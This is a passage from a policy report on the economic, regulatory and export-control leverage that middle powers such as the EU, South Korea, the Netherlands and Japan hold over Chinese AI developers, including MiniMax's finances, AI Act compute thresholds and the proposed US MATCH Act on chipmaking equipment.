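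Other Chinese companies could also replace part of any lost revenue. Alibaba owns shares in MiniMax, supplies it with cloud services and buys access to its API. It spent only $0.5 million on the API in the first half of 2026. But in *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), MiniMax asked its shareholders to raise the limit on Alibaba's purchases to $7.5 million for 2026 and $22 million for 2027. The 2027 limit is nearly double what a 5 percent market brings in a year, although Alibaba is not obliged to spend that much.

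The filings show little sign that middle powers could influence the investors themselves. The same letter lists MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, and his holding companies as the controlling shareholders. The large outside investors reported before the listing were also Chinese. Alibaba held 13.7 percent, the games company miHoYo 6.4 percent and Tencent 2.6 percent, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. Zhipu's announcement of its July sale doesn't identify the buyers beyond describing them as at least six independent investors. Some of them may well come from middle powers.

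The state's contribution is harder to measure. MiniMax and Zhipu both have subsidiaries that qualify for a 15 percent corporate tax rate instead of the usual 25 percent. The lower rate is worth very little to companies that are losing money. Any grants, subsidised computing or government contracts would matter much more.

The other four developers probably depend less on foreign customers than MiniMax does, with the possible exception of Moonshot. Moonshot, DeepSeek and ByteDance are private and do not have to publish accounts like these, so nobody can reliably repeat the calculation for them.

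- **Moonshot** looks most like MiniMax, since it sells API access abroad and lives on investors' money. How much it sells abroad is a matter of guesswork.
- **DeepSeek** has raised so much that revenue hardly matters for now. Its latest funding round would cover MiniMax's research spending at the first-half rate for about 20 years.
- **ByteDance**, like Alibaba, pays for its models out of its other businesses. A foreign government might get further by threatening TikTok than by threatening the models, because TikTok is a much larger business abroad.
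- **Alibaba** is listed and does publish accounts, but its cloud revenue would be a poor guide to what Qwen earns, since cloud customers also rent servers for other purposes. MiniMax is one of them.

Open weights further weaken the link between use and revenue, since local companies could respond to an API block by running a downloaded copy. They would not have to find a different model, so a block would do less harm to the country imposing it. That makes the threat more believable, though the revenue at stake is still small. Few companies have the hardware to run the largest models, such as Kimi K3, so blocking API access to those would still harm the country.

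Money may not be what limits training. "In AI, success isn't about how much capital or computing power you deploy," Yan said in March, as quoted in Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* (2026); he argued that the speed of improvement mattered more. At MiniMax's open day in December 2026, which Chi and Xu covered, he named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on the new M4 model. But cash helps secure computing power. Zhipu's advance payments, mainly for computing services, rose from RMB 116 million to RMB 1,244 million in the first half of 2026. A company short of cash would have trouble making such payments, but neither MiniMax nor Zhipu is close to running short.

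### Why a market may matter more than its revenue

Investors' willingness to keep funding MiniMax depends on what they expect it to earn later, and foreign markets could matter most through their effect on those expectations. MiniMax's July share sale valued it at about $12 billion, roughly 50 times its annualized first-half revenue. Investors paying that price are counting on growth, and 57 percent of MiniMax's revenue growth over the previous year came from outside mainland China.

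If losing a market that supplied 5 percent of its revenue had lowered MiniMax's share price by 5 percent just before the July share sale, the company would have raised about $61 million less for the same number of shares. That is ten times the revenue it would have lost in half a year. With a 30 percent fall in the share price, it would have raised about $366 million less, which is more than it spent on research in those six months. MiniMax could have made up the difference by selling more shares, but that would have diluted its existing shareholders. The share price might also fall by a larger percentage than revenue if investors took one ban as a sign that others would follow.

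MiniMax's bonds create a more direct risk. In July the company borrowed HK$6.5 billion (about $830 million) by selling bonds due in 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each, but they have no reason to do so if the shares are worth less than that, and MiniMax would have to repay them in cash. Shares sold for HK$268 in July, so the price had to rise by a quarter before an exchange made sense. If a foreign ban held the price down in 2027, it could cost MiniMax far more than the lost sales.

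It is much less certain that investors would react this way. MiniMax's shares rose 9.1 percent to close at HK$821 after it published its 2025 results, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. The results showed both strong foreign sales and revenue growth of 159 percent, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise. Four months later, MiniMax was selling new shares for about a third of that price while its foreign revenue was still growing quickly, so its share price can move a long way for reasons other than lost foreign sales.

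Foreign users also supply training data, which does not appear in the accounts. Zhipu says that it collects records of long coding tasks from developers who use its models, filters them and uses them in training. These records are more valuable than ordinary chat prompts because the model can learn from whether the code runs. Losing foreign developers would reduce the supply, but Chinese developers produce the same kind of record. Zhipu is also building a system in which one model writes solutions and another tests them, so it may need less data from human users over time.

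A developer's reputation abroad is even harder for a government to take away. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash in August, Zhipu offered it under the name Ox-Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It also put the model on OpenCode, a coding tool, and neither listing named Zhipu. Within a week it was the most-used model on both, processing more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Foreign developers had chosen it without knowing it was Chinese, and a rule against Chinese models would have been hard to apply until Zhipu identified itself.

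Leverage over revenue could grow if customers paid for more of the research. MiniMax spent six times its revenue on research in 2024, three times in 2025 and two and a half times in the first half of 2026, so sales are catching up. But gross profit fell as a share of research spending, from 7.9 percent in 2025 to 7.0 percent in the first half of 2026.

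## Can European and Korean AI laws bind Chinese models?

The EU and South Korea both have general AI laws that cover foreign developers, even those with no local office or staff. In the EU, a developer takes on duties when it first supplies a model there for distribution or use, whether it sells API access or publishes weights that Europeans can download. It may also have to appoint a local representative for officials to contact. If the developer breaks the rules, officials can fine it or order it to withdraw the model from the market.

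Those penalties are harder to enforce against a company with no subsidiary or assets in the territory. Officials can take a fine from a local subsidiary or bank account, but Chinese courts are unlikely to collect one for them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Every leading Chinese language model easily passes that threshold. The developer's duties depend on whether the weights are open and whether the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as major accidents or loss of control over the model. The table combines the duties listed in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) with the rule on representatives given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the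 Act.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation, and inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack | No | No | Yes |

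The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, an open model loses its exemptions and its developer has to notify the Commission. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's recitals, developers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because large training runs take so much planning. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can operate, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

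### Which Chinese models cross the line

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, gives a rough answer. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold. Since its weights are also open, DeepSeek has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary. Neither is due until August 2027, because the Act gives developers extra time for models released before August 2025.

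For newer models, it helps to solve the formula for the number of training tokens that would put a model over the threshold. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, that number depends on the share of parameters it activates for each token. The table assumes either about 6 percent, the share that China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview activates, or a hypothetical low of 2 percent.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach the EU line (10²⁵) | Tokens needed to reach the Korean line (10²⁶) |
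|---|---|---|---|
| Xing4.1-Preview | 17 billion | 98 trillion | 980 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Kimi K3, if 2% active | 56 billion | 30 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Kimi K3, if 6% active | 168 billion | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |

K3 has probably crossed the EU threshold but is probably still below the Korean one. At 6 percent, it would reach the EU threshold with less training text than DeepSeek used for V3. At 2 percent, it would need about twice as much as V3. The formula omits reinforcement learning and other later training, which the EU counts towards the total, so the real figures are somewhat higher.

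If K3's training compute exceeds the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, Moonshot must run safety tests for the European Commission and appoint an EU representative, even though it has published the model's weights. Alibaba must provide technical documentation and appoint a representative for Qwen4-Max regardless of its training compute, because its weights are closed.

### What the Commission has done so far

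Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Asked about OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

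For MiniMax, 3 percent of its 2025 revenue would be $2.4 million, so the €15 million limit (about $18 million) would apply. That is more than twice what it earned in all of Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the first nine months of 2025. A fine that large could persuade MiniMax to comply or to leave Europe. ByteDance and Alibaba would find it harder to leave, because they have other European businesses to protect.

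The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some makers of the most advanced models had to explain their security practices. More than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary, received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request gets a second one and can then be fined.

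The Commission has not published the list of recipients. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that they came from different regions, so Chinese developers may be among them. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report on requests about cyberattacks by AI systems, names only OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public sign of a formal investigation into a Chinese developer under the Act.

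The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed none of the six main Chinese developers as signatories in September 2026. Meta has not signed either, and developers that have not signed can still comply by other means. It is unclear whether any of the six has appointed an EU representative.

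Publishing training summaries is the one duty that outsiders can easily check. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades the summaries.

| Developer | Summaries found by December 2026 | Grades for transparency and usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M3 and H3 | C+ and C for M3; H3 not yet graded |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro and three image or video models | C and D+ for Seed 2.0 Pro |
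| DeepSeek | V4 | D+ and D+ |
| Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu | None listed | – |

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* scored MiniMax's M3 summary at least as high as any from OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeepSeek's among the worst. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is neither scored nor on the tracker's list of missing summaries, but that list is preliminary, and the omission does not mean that Moonshot is exempt.

The dates suggest enforcement may have had some effect. On 7 August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The Commission's requests went out 17 days later, and by early December the tracker also had summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The requests may have prompted these summaries, but the companies may already have been preparing them. AIAL also found summaries very hard to locate,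 so it may have missed some in August.

The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also has to deal with OpenAI's and Anthropic's security incidents, so it may take a while to get to a Chinese company whose only fault is a poor summary.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign AI systems that affect Korean users or markets. Its main safety duties start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a company above that threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report the results to the science ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry's draft safety notice added risk-based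 criteria to the compute threshold. On the estimates above, no Chinese model in the table is likely to qualify.

The duty to appoint a representative could apply to more of them. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists three main thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
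- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea

DeepSeek had roughly 50,000 daily users in early 2025, far below the third threshold. MiniMax's 2025 revenue would easily meet the second if the ministry counts worldwide sales.

But ignoring the duty costs very little. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The same limit applies to a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI or disobeys a corrective order. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. In the p × L > C calculation, L is therefore tiny and p is close to zero until at least January 2027.

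IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* calls the act "largely an empty shell" and looks to other laws for real oversight. DeepSeek's record supports that view, since the company changed its data practices in 2025 in response to the Korean privacy regulator, before the AI law was in force.

### How rare binding duties are

Weak as it is, the Korean law goes further than most. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty middle-power jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Of 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, six were binding. Only two of the six put a duty on the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU Act and Article 30 of the Korean one. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU, so the Korean duty may be a borderline case.)

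Most of the testing provisions let companies assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and normally relies on companies to submit their models. It can test open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 without a submission, because anyone can download them, but it cannot make Moonshot fix the weaknesses it finds.

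Counting only binding provisions can understate a government's influence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Such guidance probably has less influence on a developer in Beijing that does little business in Japan.

### If the developer leaves but the weights stay

A Chinese developer that found the EU's rules too costly could close its app and API to Europeans and forbid European use in its licence. The model would stay in use because people in Europe could still find copies of the weights online, but the one company that knows how it was trained would have no duty under EU law to test it.

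But the companies that use the model would still be in Europe. The law firm Freshfields explains that if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the model's legal provider. If Moonshot did this with K3, a German software company that built K3 into its product could inherit Moonshot's duties. Cloud companies that run K3 for European customers also have offices and bank accounts that the authorities can reach.

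This would give Europeans some protection but put little pressure on Moonshot. The German company could test K3 and add filters, but it could not summarise training data it had never seen. It would probably switch to another model, and Moonshot would lose a user who may never have paid it anything. The threat matters more to a developer with paying API customers in Europe.

A developer that stays in the market may not have to change its training either. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can comply with AI rules one market at a time, by training a single model and writing extra documents for Europe. Privacy law had wider effects because companies had to rebuild their data systems, and keeping a weaker version for other countries then made little sense.

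The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would follow it everywhere. That seems plausible for OpenAI or Google, but no major Chinese developer has signed. Article 55 could have a similar effect without the code, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in testing has to reduce the risk, which it can do by retraining the model, among other ways.

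The timing of the Act's duties also limits Europe's leverage. Zhang points out that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which leaves room to argue that its safety duties don't apply during training. On that reading, Moonshot could train a successor to K3 and use it internally without having to run any tests for the Commission until it released the model in Europe.

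## How do the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls work?

The EU's AI rules mostly apply once a developer offers a model in Europe. Export controls on chipmaking equipment act much earlier, by limiting how many chips China can make for training models. The Dutch and Japanese controls affect developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot only indirectly. Both governments license exports by a few of their own companies, which supply Chinese chip factories. Those factories make processors for firms such as Huawei, whose Ascend chips some Chinese developers now use for training.

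### Why a chip factory depends on a few toolmakers

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers, and the wafer goes through roughly the same sequence of machines for each one.

| Step | What the machine does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays down a thin film of material | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron and Kokusai (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
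| Coating | Spreads a light-sensitive layer, called resist, over the film | Tokyo Electron |
| Lithography | Shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto the resist | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Developing | Washes away part of the resist, leaving the pattern | Tokyo Electron |
| Etching | Removes the film where no resist protects it | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
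| Inspection | Measures the pattern and looks for defects | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan) |

Lithography has the fewest suppliers. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and Nikon is its only established rival in the most capable kind of DUV machine. ASML itself depends on the German company Zeiss for lenses and mirrors, and on Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, for light sources. Because Cymer is in the United States, its parts help give the US government legal authority over Dutch machines.

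A lithography machine needs its manufacturer's support long after it is sold. The laser's parts wear out, the optics drift and need recalibrating, and the manufacturer provides software updates and engineers to diagnose faults. A fab that loses this support can keep running for a while, but its machines will gradually print less accurately and stop more often. A government can therefore still affect a machine years after its export by restricting this support.

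### How older machines print finer features

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k reflects how well the fab has tuned the rest of the process. For evenly spaced lines, k cannot go below 0.25.

The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Engineers call them immersion machines because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. If k is 0.28, the narrowest line is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, so the narrowest line is about 11 nm for the same k.

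A "7-nanometre" chip, despite its name, has metal lines about 20 nm wide at their finest. One EUV exposure can print these, but one DUV exposure cannot. A fab with only DUV machines can get there in two ways:

- **Repeated exposure.** The fab prints every second line, etches the pattern, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps.
- **Self-aligned patterning.** The fab prints lines at the wider spacing, deposits a film on both sides of each and removes the originals. Two thin lines remain for every line it printed. Repeating the process gives four.

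The first method depends on overlay, which is how accurately the machine places one pattern on top of another. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, a 2 nm error makes one gap a tenth too narrow and the next a tenth too wide. The second method needs fewer exposures but much more deposition and etching, so controls on Japanese and American tools can restrict it even if the fab has plenty of lithography machines.

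Both methods take more time and produce fewer working chips. Suppose a chip has ten layers with very fine features, and 99 percent of chips survive each round of exposure and etching (both figures are invented). With one EUV round per layer, about 90 percent of the chips work. If DUV takes three rounds per layer, about 74 percent work after 30 rounds. Because DUV needs three times as many exposures and yields fewer working chips, each working chip takes about 3.7 times as many exposures. DUV machines expose wafers faster than EUV machines, which recovers some of the lost time. Extra defects are a bigger problem for AI processors than for phone chips, because AI processors are so large that one defect wastes more silicon.

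Still, the method works, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC used it to make its first 7-nanometre chips before switching to EUV. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes Chinese engineers using repeated exposure to make Huawei's Ascend chips, at higher cost and with lower yields. A ban on EUV therefore made advanced chips more expensive for China to produce but did not stop it from producing them.

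### The rules from 2019 to 2025

ASML already needed a licence to export EUV machines, so the Dutch government could stop sales without a new law. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of one to China, and ASML has never shipped one there.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American equipment to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. It also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping those fabs, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. But Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell many similar machines. After months of talks with Washington, both governments announced their own controls in March 2023.

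| Start | Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan adds 23 categories of equipment | 11 categories of deposition, four of lithography, three each of etching and cleaning, one each of heat treatment and inspection | Less advanced versions of the same machines |
| September 2023 | First Dutch DUV rule | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, and some deposition equipment | The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
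| September 2024 | Dutch extension | The 1970i and 1980i | Immersion machines with poorer overlay, and DUV machines that do not use immersion |
| April 2025 | Second Dutch extension | Some measuring and inspection equipment | Most other equipment for older kinds of chip |

The rules require exporters to apply for a licence, which officials decide on case by case, but they don't ban exports outright. Neither government names China in its rules, although Japan allows a simpler procedure for exports to 42 friendly destinations, which don't include China. Licensing still gives officials control over shipments. At the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence, which stopped some shipments of ASML's newest DUV machines to China.

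The 2023 Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay (the accuracy with which they align one layer of a chip with another) of 1.5 nm or better. ASML's 1980i fell just outside that limit. A fab with slightly less accurate machines can still use repeated exposure, though it will ruin more chips. Chinese fabs bought many DUV machines while they could, and IO+ puts the number now running in China at more than 300.

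Servicing is a larger gap. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron service equipment in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, including models that the companies can no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do the same work.

Chinese chipmakers can also evade controls that apply only to certain customers. The United States keeps a list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry. A company not on the list can order a machine for ordinary car chips and later use it for something more advanced, or pass it to a listed company. Dutch or American officials would have trouble finding out. A countrywide control prevents this because nobody in China can buy the machine, but it also ends sales to fabs that really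 do make car chips. Those sales are a large part of what ASML and the Dutch government want to protect.

### Whose leverage is it?

The machines are Dutch and Japanese, but much of the pressure behind the controls is American. Washington's main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It works roughly like this:

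1. A foreign company makes a product using American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment comes from them.
2. The company wants to send the product to a destination or customer that the US government has restricted.
3. The company then needs an American licence, even if neither the product nor the company ever enters the United States.

A related rule covers foreign machines that contain American parts. It normally applies only when those parts exceed a set share of the machine's value, but the US government can lower that share to zero for particular goods.

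The US government can punish ASML for shipments from the Netherlands that it cannot physically stop. It can fine the company, prosecute its managers, or cut it off from American customers and parts. Being cut off would hurt ASML far more than losing its Chinese sales, so the threat works even if the Dutch government objects. In 2020 Washington used the same approach to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

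American pressure has shaped Dutch policy on two ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over shipments of both models to advanced Chinese fabs because they contain American parts, so ASML needed an American licence for those shipments. In September 2024 the Netherlands began licensing both models itself. This barely loosened the restrictions on ASML's exports, but it returned the licensing decisions to the Dutch government. The United States made a similar bargain in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

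The Dutch and Japanese governments can tighten their controls without anyone's approval, but would find it hard to loosen them. If the Netherlands stopped requiring licences for immersion machines, the United States would probably remove the exemption and license the machines itself, so China's chip shortage would ease very little. If a middle power gets credit only for the scarcity that would end with its own controls, Washington deserves most of the credit for the present rules.

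Dutch and Japanese help makes American rules much easier to enforce, because local customs officers and licensing staff know the companies and can check their shipments. Both governments also have restrictions they have not yet imposed, most obviously on servicing, and these make up most of their independent leverage over Chinese AI.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties in the US Congress want to close these gaps. They introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, singles out the Netherlands and Japan as the allies whose rules the bill would bring into line. The text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), sets out a timetable:

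1. Within 60 days of the law's passage, American officials list the equipment and the Chinese facilities it covers. They start negotiating with allies immediately.
2. By day 150, they either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted matching controls or give Congress a list of those that have not.
3. For the countries on that list, they extend American controls to the equipment, its components and its servicing.
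4. If an ally adopts matching controls later, they may lift the American ones. If it then weakens its controls, they must restore them.

Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is already taking verifiable steps to comply. An ally therefore has eight months at most. The law would expire after five years.

The bill goes well beyond the current Dutch and Japanese rules. It covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", along with several kinds of deposition and etching equipment. These controls would apply throughout China, except at existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. A second set of controls would cover nearly any equipment going to fabs that make advanced chips, companies such as Huawei and SMIC, and Chinese toolmakers. Officials would have to refuse licences as a matter of policy. Servicing includes remote help, software updates, training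 and troubleshooting, so ASML could not avoid the rule by advising Chinese engineers over a video call.

The bill's legal reach is equally broad. It would cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content, or with a chip presumed to be made with American technology or equipment. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, so the bill would still cover ASML's machines if the company replaced Cymer's light sources with Japanese ones.

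The threat to the Dutch government works differently from a threat to block an app. If the Americans can enforce the law, ASML loses the restricted sales whether or not the government complies. By complying, the government would mainly gain control over the licences, as it did with the 1970i and 1980i. But it would have little to decide if the policy is to refuse licences, and by not complying, ministers could at least tell Beijing that the decision was Washington's. They may therefore be less willing to comply than the bill's sponsors expect.

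### The arguments for and against it

The bill's sponsors mainly complain that existing controls penalise American companies without stopping China. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) argues that allied companies replace the American tools that Washington keeps out of Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk adds that the United States has usually adopted stricter controls first and given its allies time to catch up, and that Congress now thinks they have had long enough. IO+ cites FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill and thinks DUV lithography is easier to control than anything else China needs to make AI chips. The physics supports much of this, because Chinese fabs make advanced processors without EUV by repeatedly exposing wafers on immersion DUV machines. Those machines and their upkeep therefore matter more than almost anything else ASML still sells to China.

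The Dutch government formally rejected the proposed US MATCH Act in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry objected mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders, which it called "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). A minister could oppose China having these machines, or favour tighter limits on servicing them, and still want The Hague to decide.

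Dutch critics also doubt that Washington applies its own security arguments consistently, since it let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The complaint is fair, but it is a better argument for restricting Nvidia than for continuing to service Chinese fabs.

The Japanese government's position on the bill is less clear. The bill would affect Japanese companies, since Nikon makes immersion machines and Tokyo Electron sells and services several other types of equipment it covers. If either Japan or the Netherlands complied before the other, its companies would lose business to those that had not yet complied, until the American deadline. A shared deadline reduces this problem, which is one of the better arguments for the bill's design.

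ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. Other critics think that Chinese engineers would respond to a servicing ban by taking apart and copying the machines they already have. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, supports limiting sales. He told a Dutch newspaper that even if sales continue, Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

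The disagreement is mostly about timing. Suppose Chinese toolmakers would match today's immersion machines in eight years if ASML kept selling, and in five if it stopped (both figures are invented). Stopping would restrict Chinese fabs for five years, but it would also give China its own machines three years earlier, after which the Netherlands would have little left to withhold. Someone who thinks the next five years of AI matter most should accept that tradeoff, but someone who expects a longer contest, or hopes to use the threat of a cutoff in future negotiations, might not.

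ASML is probably right that restrictions give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy local tools. A Chinese fab has little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic machine while it can get a better one from ASML, and toolmakers improve partly by learning from the fabs that use their products. But China has had a strong reason to replace ASML since it lost access to EUV in 2019, and Chinese fabs were still buying billions of dollars' worth of Dutch DUV machines up to early 2026. This suggests that substitution is slow even when the incentive is strong, though it does not show how much a complete cutoff would speed it up. ASML has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, and American toolmakers have an interest in seeing their foreign competitors face the same restrictions.

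A cutoff would affect memory chips as well as AI processors, because China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML equipment. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that losing deliveries or servicing would reduce their output and raise prices, including for American cloud companies, during a worldwide memory shortage. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to retaliate against a cutoff, for example by restricting raw materials.

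### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In July the sponsors moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). All three bills face significant opposition in the technology industry, according to a news article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

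The plan seemed close to succeeding on 3 December, when Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Negotiators had also softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than be banned from doing so.

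That change could matter a great deal, depending on how the Commerce Department used it. If officials refused every application, the effect would be the same as the original ban. If they approved most of them, little would change for Chinese fabs. They could also grant or withhold permission to maintain Dutch machines as leverage in wider trade talks with China.

By 8 December the bill was in doubt again. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for further limits on chip technology. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to lobby against the bill, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. A delay would let ASML and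 Tokyo Electron keep servicing advanced Chinese fabs under Dutch and Japanese rules. It would also give the fabs more time to stockpile machines and spare parts, a risk noted in the bill's text.

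## How far have equipment controls cut China's supply of AI chips?

Chinese chipmakers spent more on foreign equipment after the American controls of 2022. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected sales figures from five leading toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Customers in China spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue. They also bought most of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold that year.

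This spending is a poor guide to China's supply of AI chips because factories that make chips for cars or washing machines need many of the same kinds of equipment, often in older versions that governments still allow. The sales figures are more useful for seeing which countries gained business when the United States tightened its rules.

### Who gained the sales

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to separate the effect of the American controls from other changes in the same years. For *Throwing sand in the chips*, they collected monthly data on exports of 32 kinds of semiconductor product from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared the change in sales of controlled products to China with the change in sales of the same products to other countries, and of uncontrolled products to China.

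Suppose, hypothetically, that Japan's exports of a controlled machine rise by 80 percent to China and by 20 percent elsewhere. China's purchases have then grown by 50 percent relative to other buyers' (1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5). If China's purchases of uncontrolled products also grew by 10 percent relative to other buyers', general Chinese demand probably explains that part of the increase. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 leaves an increase of about 36 percent to attribute to the controls.

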